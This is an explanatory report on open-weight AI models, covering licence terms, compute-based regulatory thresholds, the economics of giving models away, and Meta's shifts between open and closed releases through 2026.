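# Big technology companies' open-weight AI strategies and the regulation of frontier models

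## What is an open-weight model, and when does the law call a model powerful?

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model that anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Chinese company Alibaba have all published open-weight models, mostly free of charge, and several of them also sell access to models they have not published. Governments have written rules for the most capable models, but those rules are a poor fit for open-weight models, which their makers cannot take back after release.

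A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, describes two stages of training, which sets the weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions, do better at tasks such as coding, and behave safely. Anyone who has the trained weights can run the model. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which is too much for a laptop but manageable for a company with its own servers.

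### Service, hosting and download

The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights. Customers send questions over the internet, through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer sees the traffic, can turn a customer away, and can change or withdraw the model. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* (2026), a column on AI infrastructure, notes that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in mid-2026, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working.

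In managed hosting, a cloud company runs the model on its own machines and charges customers to use it, so customers never handle the weights. The company may host a closed model by agreement with the developer, or an open-weight model, whose published licence often permits hosting without a separate agreement.

A user who downloads a model gets the file itself. The user then pays only for hardware and electricity, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), and can train the model further on private data without sending that data to anyone. The same open-weight model is commonly available both as a download and through a cloud service. Under EU law, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company puts a model on the market whether it provides the model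 through an API, a cloud service, a download or a copy on the customer's own machines, and whether or not anyone pays. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's public repository is still the provider.

### Open weights and open source

Companies and newspapers often call every downloadable model "open source". In software, the term has a settled definition, which a non-profit called the Open Source Initiative maintains. The program must come with its source code, and the licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of work. This definition fits AI models badly, because nobody writes the weights by hand and the code that runs a model explains little about how the weights were produced. So in October 2024 the Initiative published a separate definition for AI.

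The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must still describe it in full.

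Meta immediately rejected the definition, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). A Meta spokesperson said that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that the older definitions do not capture the complexity of current models, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024).

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that "open or closed" is the wrong question for AI. It divides a system into eight components, including computing hardware, data, code, weights and operating records, and a developer can open each one to a different degree. Reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line on training data.

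In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative points out that Llama's licence fails even the old definition of open-source software, because it restricts who may use the model and for what. Meta's complaint about complexity does not answer this objection. The Initiative cannot stop anyone from calling a model "open source", but the term now carries some legal weight because the EU exempts certain "free and open-source" models from part of its paperwork.

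Three kinds of release come up again and again.

**Permissive licences** such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, both written for ordinary software, let anyone use, change and sell the material with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright and licence notices. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* lists Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the latest models from France's Mistral under Apache 2.0, and GLM-5, from China's Zhipu AI, under MIT. OpenMDW, a newer permissive licence that the Linux Foundation introduced in 2025, covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data in a single text. Nvidia announced in May 2026 that it would use OpenMDW for future releases of four model families. The OpenMDW project's *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026) counted 48 groups of releases under the licence by August.

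**Meta's Llama community licence.** Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Users are counted only at release, so the clause applies to a few companies that were already that large, but not to a start-up that passes the threshold later. Everyone else must follow Meta's use policy and display "Built with Llama" on products that contain the model. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the user's own intellectual property loses the licence. The Open Source Initiative objects that newer versions exclude people in the European Union. Meta lists this restriction for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

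**Fully documented releases.** A licence sets out how people may use the files they receive, but not which files a developer must release. Olmo, from the American research institute Ai2, comes with its training data, training code and copies of the model saved during training. Researchers used these to insert new information into the data and watch the model memorise or forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone. Releases like this are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term for nearly everything the large companies give away.

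### Fine-tuning, derivatives and distillation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change what it does. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts. Common shortcuts adjust only a small set of added numbers and leave the original weights unchanged, which takes hours on one high-end chip, according to *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. Developers of closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning too, but they usually keep the resulting weights.

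Fine-tuning produces a derivative model, and the licence on the original determines what developers may do with the derivative. They can sell an altered Apache-licensed model on closed terms, but if they alter Llama, they own the alterations and must pass on Meta's agreement with them.

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student gains some of the teacher's ability for much less than the teacher cost. Closed models can be distilled too, because the method requires only the teacher's outputs, not its weights. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter Llama model to improve the smaller Llamas during post-training. Under Meta's licence, anyone who trains a model on the larger model's outputs and distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama".

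### Why a download is hard to regulate

Product law generally assumes that the maker can still correct problems after the sale. A car company can recall cars with faulty brakes, and a software company can ship a patch. Nobel and colleagues observe that once weights are public, the developer cannot enforce safeguards, patch the copies in circulation or prevent harmful uses. It also cannot monitor how people use the model.

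Meta's licence shows how far legal control outruns practical control here. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Meta has no switch that would make this happen, and it may never learn that the copy exists. Safety behaviour is no more secure. Developers put much of it in during post-training, and anyone with the weights can carry on training and take it out again. (How much harm follows is a separate question, and a contested one.)

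European law expects providers of the riskiest models to keep assessing and reducing risk throughout the model's life. A company that has released weights can keep assessing risk, but its fixes reach only new versions and the copies that it or a cooperative host runs. Managed hosting partly helps because the host can see misuse and cut off a customer, but the customer can then download the same weights and keep using the model.

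So with an open-weight model most of the law's leverage comes before release, and regulators need a test they can apply early.

### Counting operations

"Frontier model" usually means a model among the most capable of its time. Definitions in words tend to compare a model with others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, proposes to include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A company planning a training run cannot easily tell from such a definition whether its model will qualify. Several laws therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

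For most language models the count comes from a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D the number of tokens in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the six comes from. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or another 4N. That gives 6N per token and 6ND for the whole run. The formula leaves out some compute that depends on how much text the model processes at once, because in large models it is usually a small amount.

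One example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It is an old model by now, but Meta published both its size, 405 billion parameters, and the amount of its training data, 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips would need almost two and a half years to reach it if they ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in a worked example.

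The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that much. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. US state legislators have used the same figure. Llama 3.1 405B falls well short of it, so the model counted as powerful under the EU's rule but not under the order. A model of its size would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the US threshold.

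The EU also uses training compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. Under the Commission's rough test, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach this threshold.

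### What the count misses

The Llama family shows one weakness of compute thresholds. Training on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model and 7.2 × 10^23 for the 8-billion one, both under the EU threshold. Yet Meta improved these smaller models using the large one, and the Commission's guidelines do not require a developer to count the compute that trained a distillation teacher. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes the general point that, with distillation, what a model can do no longer depends only on the size of its own training run.

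File size is also a poor guide to how much compute a model took to train. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the parameters active for each token as N, the model size used to estimate training compute, so a model with a very large file can have a modest estimate.

Models also use compute after training, when they answer questions. This stage is called inference. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can outperform a model with more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. This hundredfold reduction is a possibility rather than a measured average, but none of the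 threshold regimes the paper reviews attaches any duty to inference. When the weights are downloaded, the user decides how much inference compute to use.

A threshold that once covered a few leading models also covers more every year, because developers learn to get more from each operation and chips become cheaper. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

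The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and has two ways to correct for errors. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission may designate a model below it. Compute remains in the statutes because it is convenient. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent. Capability tests come closer to measuring what the law is meant to regulate, but they are also imperfect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a single benchmark score, measured with one inference compute budget, cannot fully describe what a frontier model can do.

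*Beyond Training* concludes that compute is useful as a first screen for finding models that deserve a closer look, and this seems about right. But the screen needs to be more reliable for open-weight models. If a closed model turns out to be more capable than its training compute suggested, a regulator can still require the provider to change it, whereas changes to an open-weight model won't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

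## How does a company earn money from a model it gives away?

Companies that publish a model's weights usually expect to earn the money back by selling something else. Using a model requires chips, data and people to maintain it, and a company that gives away the model often sells one of these. Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink.

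For example, an insurer might want to use AI to sort claims (all figures here are invented). The project would save $100,000 a year but cost $110,000, with $50,000 in model fees and $60,000 for computing, so the insurer drops the idea. If a cloud company then releases an equally good model for free, the project costs only $60,000. The insurer goes ahead, and the cloud company sells $60,000 of computing that it would not otherwise have sold. The company loses no fees from this insurer, which would not have paid them, but it does lose fees from customers who would have kept paying for the model. The new computing sales have to make up for that loss.

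The argument that free software draws users to the paid products around it predates AI. Habibi (2025) notes in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that most research on why firms open up their own software gives this reason.

### What the company sells instead

Managed hosting is the most direct way to earn money from a free model. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges businesses for running them on its cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). But other clouds can usually host Qwen too, so Alibaba has to win that business on price and service. A cloud company can also earn hosting fees from open models that somebody else paid to train.

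Nvidia sells the chips, so it has less reason to care which cloud provider wins. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that open models were bringing large enterprises, software firms and industrial companies into AI, CIO Dive reported. The logic is sound, though he was promoting his own sales. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, which describes the plan partly as a way to keep developers on Nvidia hardware if Chinese models move to Huawei's chips. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice-president, also said that building large models strains the company's own computing, storage and networking systems, which helps its engineers plan the next generation. Some of the spending would therefore be useful to Nvidia even if nobody downloaded the models.

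Other companies sell support and legal protection. Models released under the Apache 2.0 licence come "as is", without a warranty. A bank that downloads one has no vendor to call when the system fails or to share the cost if a copyright holder sues over the training data. A vendor can charge for a support contract and for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the customer's legal costs and damages. Software companies have sold support for free programs for decades.

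Data platforms such as Databricks and Snowflake store and analyse other companies' business records. A model that answers questions about a firm's sales needs access to its sales records, and it is often easiest to fine-tune a model where the data is already stored. So a good free model makes the platform more useful. Databricks also bought a model developer, MosaicML, in 2023.

Advertising is a less direct way to earn money from a free model. For OpenAI the leading model is the business goal, whereas Meta may treat advanced AI as a tool for its other businesses, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). If a better model makes Instagram more engaging, Meta can sell more advertising, and a rival with the same weights still does not have Instagram's users. *Meta Sparks A Price War* adds that advertising income lets Meta and Google subsidise their models. This explains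 how Meta can afford to give a model away, but its reason for doing so has to be better products, weaker competitors or outside help.

Some evidence suggests that releasing a model brings a company outside help. Habibi found that research activity among people who work on language models rose significantly after Meta released the first LLaMA. In August 2026, Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing open-weight models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Xu and colleagues. The count probably overstates the benefit to Alibaba, since a version of Qwen tuned to one firm's documents does little to improve the next Qwen. Faster software for running the model, or a method that works on any model, helps more, but competitors can use those too.

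A developer that gives away a model forgoes data as well as fees, because people who run the weights on their own machines send it none. Meta's prices give a rough idea of what that data is worth. Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for its Muse Spark 1.3 model, or $0.10 and $0.20 if the customer lets Meta use the traffic to improve its products, a discount of more than 90 per cent. Meta also presents the cheaper tier as a way to attract new developers, so the discount is not purely payment for data.

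### When release pays

A release makes commercial sense when

ΔP > L + H

Here ΔP is the extra profit on complements, including the value to the company of outside improvements. L is the income the company loses from the model itself, minus the cost of serving customers. H is the profit it loses elsewhere because rivals can now use the model.

ΔP depends heavily on how much of the new spending the company captures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release leads customers to spend an extra $1 billion on computing. A chip company that captures half of this at a 60 per cent margin gains $300 million. A cloud company that captures 15 per cent at a 30 per cent margin gains $45 million. If L and H total $100 million for each company, the chip company should release the model and the cloud company should not. For a start-up that sells only access to its model, ΔP is almost zero.

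The condition fits Habibi's data on model releases reasonably well. A ten-point lead over the best existing open model, on a 100-point benchmark, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower likelihood that the developer would open its own. Opening a model with a bigger lead gives up more income and helps rivals more. For-profit developers opened models less often than others, but the large technology companies opened them more often than other for-profit firms. These are correlations from the early years of language models, and they don't establish executives' reasons.

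In Habibi's theory, a firm with few products of its own prefers to sell its model, while a firm that owned most of the possible applications might gain little from outsiders' improvements compared with its own research. Firms in between gain most from opening their models. Because language models have so many uses, even the largest technology companies may belong to this middle group.

Companies' public positions on open weights also tend to match how they earn money, though less closely. When Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed a letter in support of open weights in July 2026, Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that how a company earns money helps predict its position. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign, but Google and OpenAI did, even though they also sell mostly closed models. Signing a letter requires very little of a company, so the models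 it releases are better evidence of its position.

Once a rival has released an equally good model, a company can no longer charge much for its own, so it gives up less revenue by releasing it (L shrinks). The extra profit it can expect from related products (ΔP) also shrinks, because customers already have a free model and have bought the computing to run it. The remaining benefit may be the chance to steer developers towards the company's own chips or tools. Nvidia is in roughly this position now that strong Chinese models are available free.

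### What the customer pays

All of this assumes that free weights actually save customers money. Suppose a business can rent a server for $20,000 a month and run an open-weight model on it for another $0.50 per million tokens. A closed service that does the job equally well charges $5 per million. (These numbers are invented, and real price lists charge separately for input and output.) Each million tokens that the business processes itself saves $4.50, so it breaks even at

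20,000 / (5 − 0.50) ≈ 4,444 million tokens

or about 4.4 billion tokens a month. Below that, the closed service is cheaper even though the open model is free.

The server costs the same whether or not anyone is using it, so idle time is expensive. If the server can process 10 billion tokens in a month of continuous work, and the business needs one engineer at $15,000 a month to look after it, the cost per million tokens looks like this:

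| Tokens a month | Share of capacity | Server and running cost | With an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | $20.50 | $35.50 |
| 2 billion | 20% | $10.50 | $18.00 |
| 4.44 billion | 44% | $5.00 | $8.38 |
| 8 billion | 80% | $3.00 | $4.88 |
| 10 billion | 100% | $2.50 | $4.00 |

Including the engineer's pay raises break-even to about 7.8 billion tokens, which few offices could reach. Only about 160 of the roughly 720 hours in a month are working hours, so a server that is fully loaded during those hours and idle otherwise uses 22 per cent of its capacity. Its tokens cost about $9.50 per million, excluding the engineer's pay.

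The assumed capacity is also high compared with recent hardware estimates. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) puts its fastest set-up, sixteen Nvidia A100 chips costing $240,000, at 800 tokens a second. Running day and night, it would process about 2.1 billion tokens a month, less than half of what the business in the example needs to break even. The A100 is an old chip and newer servers are much faster, but a buyer should check the capacity figure before any other.

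Pan and colleagues calculated how long a company would take to recover the price of its own hardware at 2025 prices. Their estimates range from 0.3 months, if a small model replaces the expensive Claude 4 Opus, to 69 months, if the very large Kimi K2 replaces GPT-5. Most buyers would wait longer, because the calculation leaves out staff and maintenance costs and assumes the machines are fully busy during working hours. A company that used its hardware half as much would wait roughly twice as long.

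The price of the closed service matters just as much. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists output prices of $25 to $50 per million tokens for three leading closed models in 2026. If the closed service in the example charged $25, break-even would fall to about 820 million tokens, provided the open model could do the same work. At Meta's discounted prices, the closed service costs less than the $0.50 the business spends just to run its own model, so self-hosting does not break even at any volume.

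As a third choice, most customers can pay a cloud company to run the open model. A host serves many customers at once, so its machines are rarely idle and one team of engineers looks after all of them. If a host charged $1 per million tokens, it would be cheaper than the customer's own server even at full load. At $3, the customer would need to process 8 billion tokens a month for its own server to be cheaper, even before paying an engineer. So for many businesses, the cheapest way to use a free model is to rent computing from a cloud company, which is the result the cloud company wants. Businesses that run their own servers anyway often have reasons other than cost, such as rules about where their data may go.

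### Open the small model, sell the large one

Many developers release some models and charge for others. Habibi describes Google as keeping its larger models closed while opening smaller ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta's Muse Glimmer models, released in August 2026, can run on a laptop and that Meta trained them by distillation from the larger, proprietary Muse Spark.

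The release condition explains why a company would give away a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model would earn little as a paid service, so L is small, and it gives rivals little that they could not build themselves. But developers learn to use it, and when a task is too hard for it, the same company's paid model is an obvious next step.

Companies sometimes depart from this tendency. In late July 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* argued that the cost of frontier models makes closed weights "increasingly inevitable", and predicted that Meta was unlikely to open its Muse Spark models soon. Within two weeks, Meta said it would open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. The cost argument still applies to companies whose investors expect a return from the model itself, but it is weaker for Meta, which sells advertising.

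Xu and colleagues suggest another reason for a company to withhold some tools and technical details. A customer that builds a product on a model learns which instructions work, where the model fails and how to test it. This knowledge makes it cheaper to stay with the same family of models. Published tools and technical details also help the customer, but some of them make it easier to adopt a rival's model later.

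In Xu and colleagues' mathematical model, a developer that cannot keep its customers opens everything and charges a high fee while it can. If customers learn enough to be worth keeping, the developer becomes less open to make leaving harder. If they learn a great deal, it cuts its fee and opens up again, though not completely, because their own experience now keeps them. A law requiring full openness could then backfire, because the developer would expect to lose its customers anyway and would stop offering the low fee. These results are theoretical, and Xu and colleagues find that the harm can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to another model.

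Some developers publish a model's weights and charge the companies that host it. Meta receives a percentage of the revenue of companies that host Llama, according to a court filing unsealed in March 2025 in a copyright case against Meta and reported in The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*. The filing does not name the hosts that pay. Llama's public licence doesn't require ordinary hosts to share revenue, so the money presumably comes from separate contracts.

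Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, lets anyone download its Kimi K3 model, published in July 2026, and use it internally for free. But its licence requires any company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to get a share of revenue from the deals. Moonshot has no large cloud business of its own that would benefit from a free model, so it seeks payment from companies that do. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud.

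### Who gains power from a free model?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that "open" AI can strengthen the companies that already dominate the industry. Building and running large models takes computing power, data and skilled labour that few companies have, and downloading a model's weights provides none of these. People who build on a free model still rent machines from the same few cloud companies. A company that makes a popular free tool also influences how other developers work. Most developers have built models with PyTorch, which came from Meta, or TensorFlow, which came from Google, and work done with these tools fits easily into those companies' own systems.

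According to the complement argument, if free models raise demand for computing, the companies that own computing capacity gain, which is why some of them pay for the models. It is still disputed whether customers and smaller developers also gain.

A direct test would compare today's cloud and chip markets with the same markets without open releases, which nobody can observe. Individual cases are suggestive at best, and Moonshot's supports both sides. Interconnected reports that practically nobody in the United States had heard of the company until users found its open models good and cheap for coding, so openness let a newcomer into the market. But when Kimi K3 became popular, Moonshot ran short of computing power and had to pause new sign-ups. It almost certainly needs other companies' clouds to meet demand.

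Defenders of open weights reply that customers can leave a developer that raises a model's price or retires it, because they can keep the same version and take it to another host. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in ITPro's *Big tech faces an adapt or die predicament*, lists control over hosting, upgrades and the location of data among the main attractions for businesses.

The invented business from earlier pays the closed service $40,000 a month for 8 billion tokens. Its own server and engineer would cost $39,000, so threatening to run the model itself would give it little bargaining power. A host charging $1 per million tokens would cost only $8,000, so the closed service would have to take a threat to switch seriously. The customer's bargaining power therefore comes mostly from competition between hosts. A licence like Kimi K3's weakens it a little, because every large host must make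 a deal with the same developer and may pass on the cost.

I think the reply succeeds as far as hosts are concerned.

 

The argument is less convincing for model families, because of the know-how that Xu and colleagues describe, and weaker still for chips. A customer that moves Qwen from one cloud to another may well use Nvidia's chips on both. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) argues that Nvidia's advantage lies less in the chip than in the systems, software and supply chain around it, and free weights do not give a competitor any of those.

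Nvidia is now also trying to buy a large part of the distribution. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, about 86 times the site's yearly revenue. Estrada (2026) attributes the price to the site's strategic position rather than its current business. Nvidia promised to keep the site open and not to require its own hardware, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026). That promise would still allow subtler advantages, such as default settings that work best on Nvidia chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to an October article, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

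## Why did Meta open, close and reopen its models?

Meta published the weights of its best language models from 2023 to 2025, kept the next one closed in April 2026, and promised four months later to start publishing weights again. Most of its income came from advertising throughout, so that alone cannot explain the changes.

### Llama, from researchers to businesses

In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta lost control of who had them. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that also allowed commercial use.

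Meta included the 700-million-user clause in the Llama 2 licence and kept it in later ones. The few companies it affects, such as Google and Apple, are also the ones best placed to use a free Llama against Meta. The clause therefore reduces the profit Meta could lose to rivals and drives away hardly any developers. It may also explain some of the hosting revenue in the 2025 court filing, since a cloud company above the threshold has to negotiate a licence with Meta.

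The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences also prohibited using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta replaced this ban with its "Llama" naming rule when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

Meta introduced the limit on European users with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. People who live in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, get no licence to the multimodal models, though they may use products that others have built on them. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. The limit at first covered only two sizes of model, but by 2025 it covered all of Llama 4, because every model in that generation handles images.

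Zuckerberg gave his reasons for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published with Llama 3.1. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, he wrote, and he did not want to depend on a closed AI supplier in the same way. Meta did not sell access to models, so giving them away cost it no revenue. On safety, he argued that outsiders can inspect an open model, and that governments and large companies have the computing power to hold off people who misuse one. He also doubted that closing models would keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights. (Meta was opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that same summer.)

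Zuckerberg's commitment to open models was already conditional in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing them if a model's abilities became qualitatively different and releasing it no longer seemed responsible.

At that point Meta led in open models. SemiAnalysis, which researches the AI industry, considers Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B the best open models when they came out. Joe Spisak, who ran product management for Meta's generative AI, predicted in Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B* that open and closed models would converge in quality.

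Meta lost its lead in open models when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Chinese open models were already strong, and many developers found the new Llamas worse than Meta's scores suggested. Meta had entered a specially tuned chat version in a popular public ranking, and the version it released ranked far lower. Meta also postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

### A new laboratory and a closed model

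In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

At the end of July, Zuckerberg published a letter on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source, but he didn't commit to either releasing or withholding its most advanced models. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta's AI superintelligence breakthrough* said Meta would no longer release them, and The Decoder drew the same conclusion more tentatively.

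Meta released Muse Spark, the new division's first model, with closed weights on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, so Meta never announced a permanent change of policy. Some websites have since written about a "Llama 5", but Meta's developer site lists only Llama 3 and Llama 4 alongside the Muse models.

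One explanation for closing Muse Spark is cost. AlgeriaTech's *The Company That Championed Open Source Just Changed Course* put Meta's capital spending for 2026 at $115 billion to $135 billion and pointed to a planned paid service. When that service opened in July with Muse Spark 1.1, one of Zuckerberg's arguments from 2024 no longer held, because Meta now had model fees to lose. But those fees were unlikely to pay for much of the spending, because Meta priced the model far below its rivals, whose prices Zuckerberg called "very extreme", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

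Safety was probably not the main reason for the April decision. According to SemiAnalysis, Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models with public weights, on most benchmarks. Anyone planning to misuse a model could already download one that was better at most things. General benchmarks can miss a dangerous skill in a field such as biology, though, so the comparison doesn't rule safety out.

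Competition does not obviously explain the closure either, because a company loses little by giving away a lagging model. Meta may have wanted to avoid a second lukewarm open release after Llama 4, though there is no direct evidence of this. Zuckerberg later said the reason was that the laboratory had to get "up and running" first. That fits the dates, since *Life After Llama* points out that Muse Spark was Meta's first model in a year and came from a division only nine months old.

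### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's engineers reduced this to under 20, so it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

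Press accounts differed on what Glimmer was. Meta's model card, reproduced in arpecious's *Optime 30B*, describes it as "distilled from Muse Spark", which means it is a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one. Patience (2026) notes in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that on the day Meta released Glimmer, it also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model only five days earlier. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* was therefore wrong to call Glimmer "nearly identical" to Muse Spark and to say that Muse Spark would stay closed.

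Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta would release the weights within a few weeks. Meta took more than nine weeks, publishing them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is version 1.2.

The open model has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up about 1.6 terabytes, so those machines must hold a compressed version.

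Meta released the model under its own Muse Model License, which is more restrictive than Glimmer's licence. It has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. Others presumably have to pay or ask permission. The weights also differ from those of the original 1.2 because Meta gave the open version extra safety training. Meta published detailed safety results with the weights and promised the full evaluation report later, but it did not say it would release the training data.

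Meta has also kept its newer models closed.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Published 15 October, own licence |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Published at launch, Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Closed at launch, later release undecided |
| Muse Wonder | By October | Closed, and Meta intends to keep it so |

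When Meta launched version 1.3, it had not decided whether to publish the model, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang has since said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

### What Zuckerberg asked of Washington

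Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on the day Meta released Glimmer. He argues that AI is most dangerous when one company, government or machine controls the best systems. He says a superintelligent lawyer would let someone win unfairly in court if nobody else had one, but courts would work better than they do now if everyone did. He wants the government to help spread AI widely.

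The first concerns distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against rivals who distil their models. Zuckerberg wants policy to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and thinks the United States cannot lead in open models otherwise. Meta itself did not follow this principle until July 2024, when it began letting users train other models on Llama's outputs. A company that is catching up also gains more from unrestricted distillation than the companies ahead of it.

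He complains that American laboratories face many restrictions on training data that foreign ones do not, and asks the government to reduce this "friction". He does not name the restrictions or propose a legal text, so how far he wants to go is unclear. Copyright is a likely one, since authors and publishers have sued Meta and other developers over training data.

He opposes restrictions on foreign open models, which would leave Americans with worse AI, and wants American models to win by being better. But he supports export controls on chips. This combination suits Meta because the controls slow Chinese laboratories, while Meta stays free to study and use whatever those laboratories publish.

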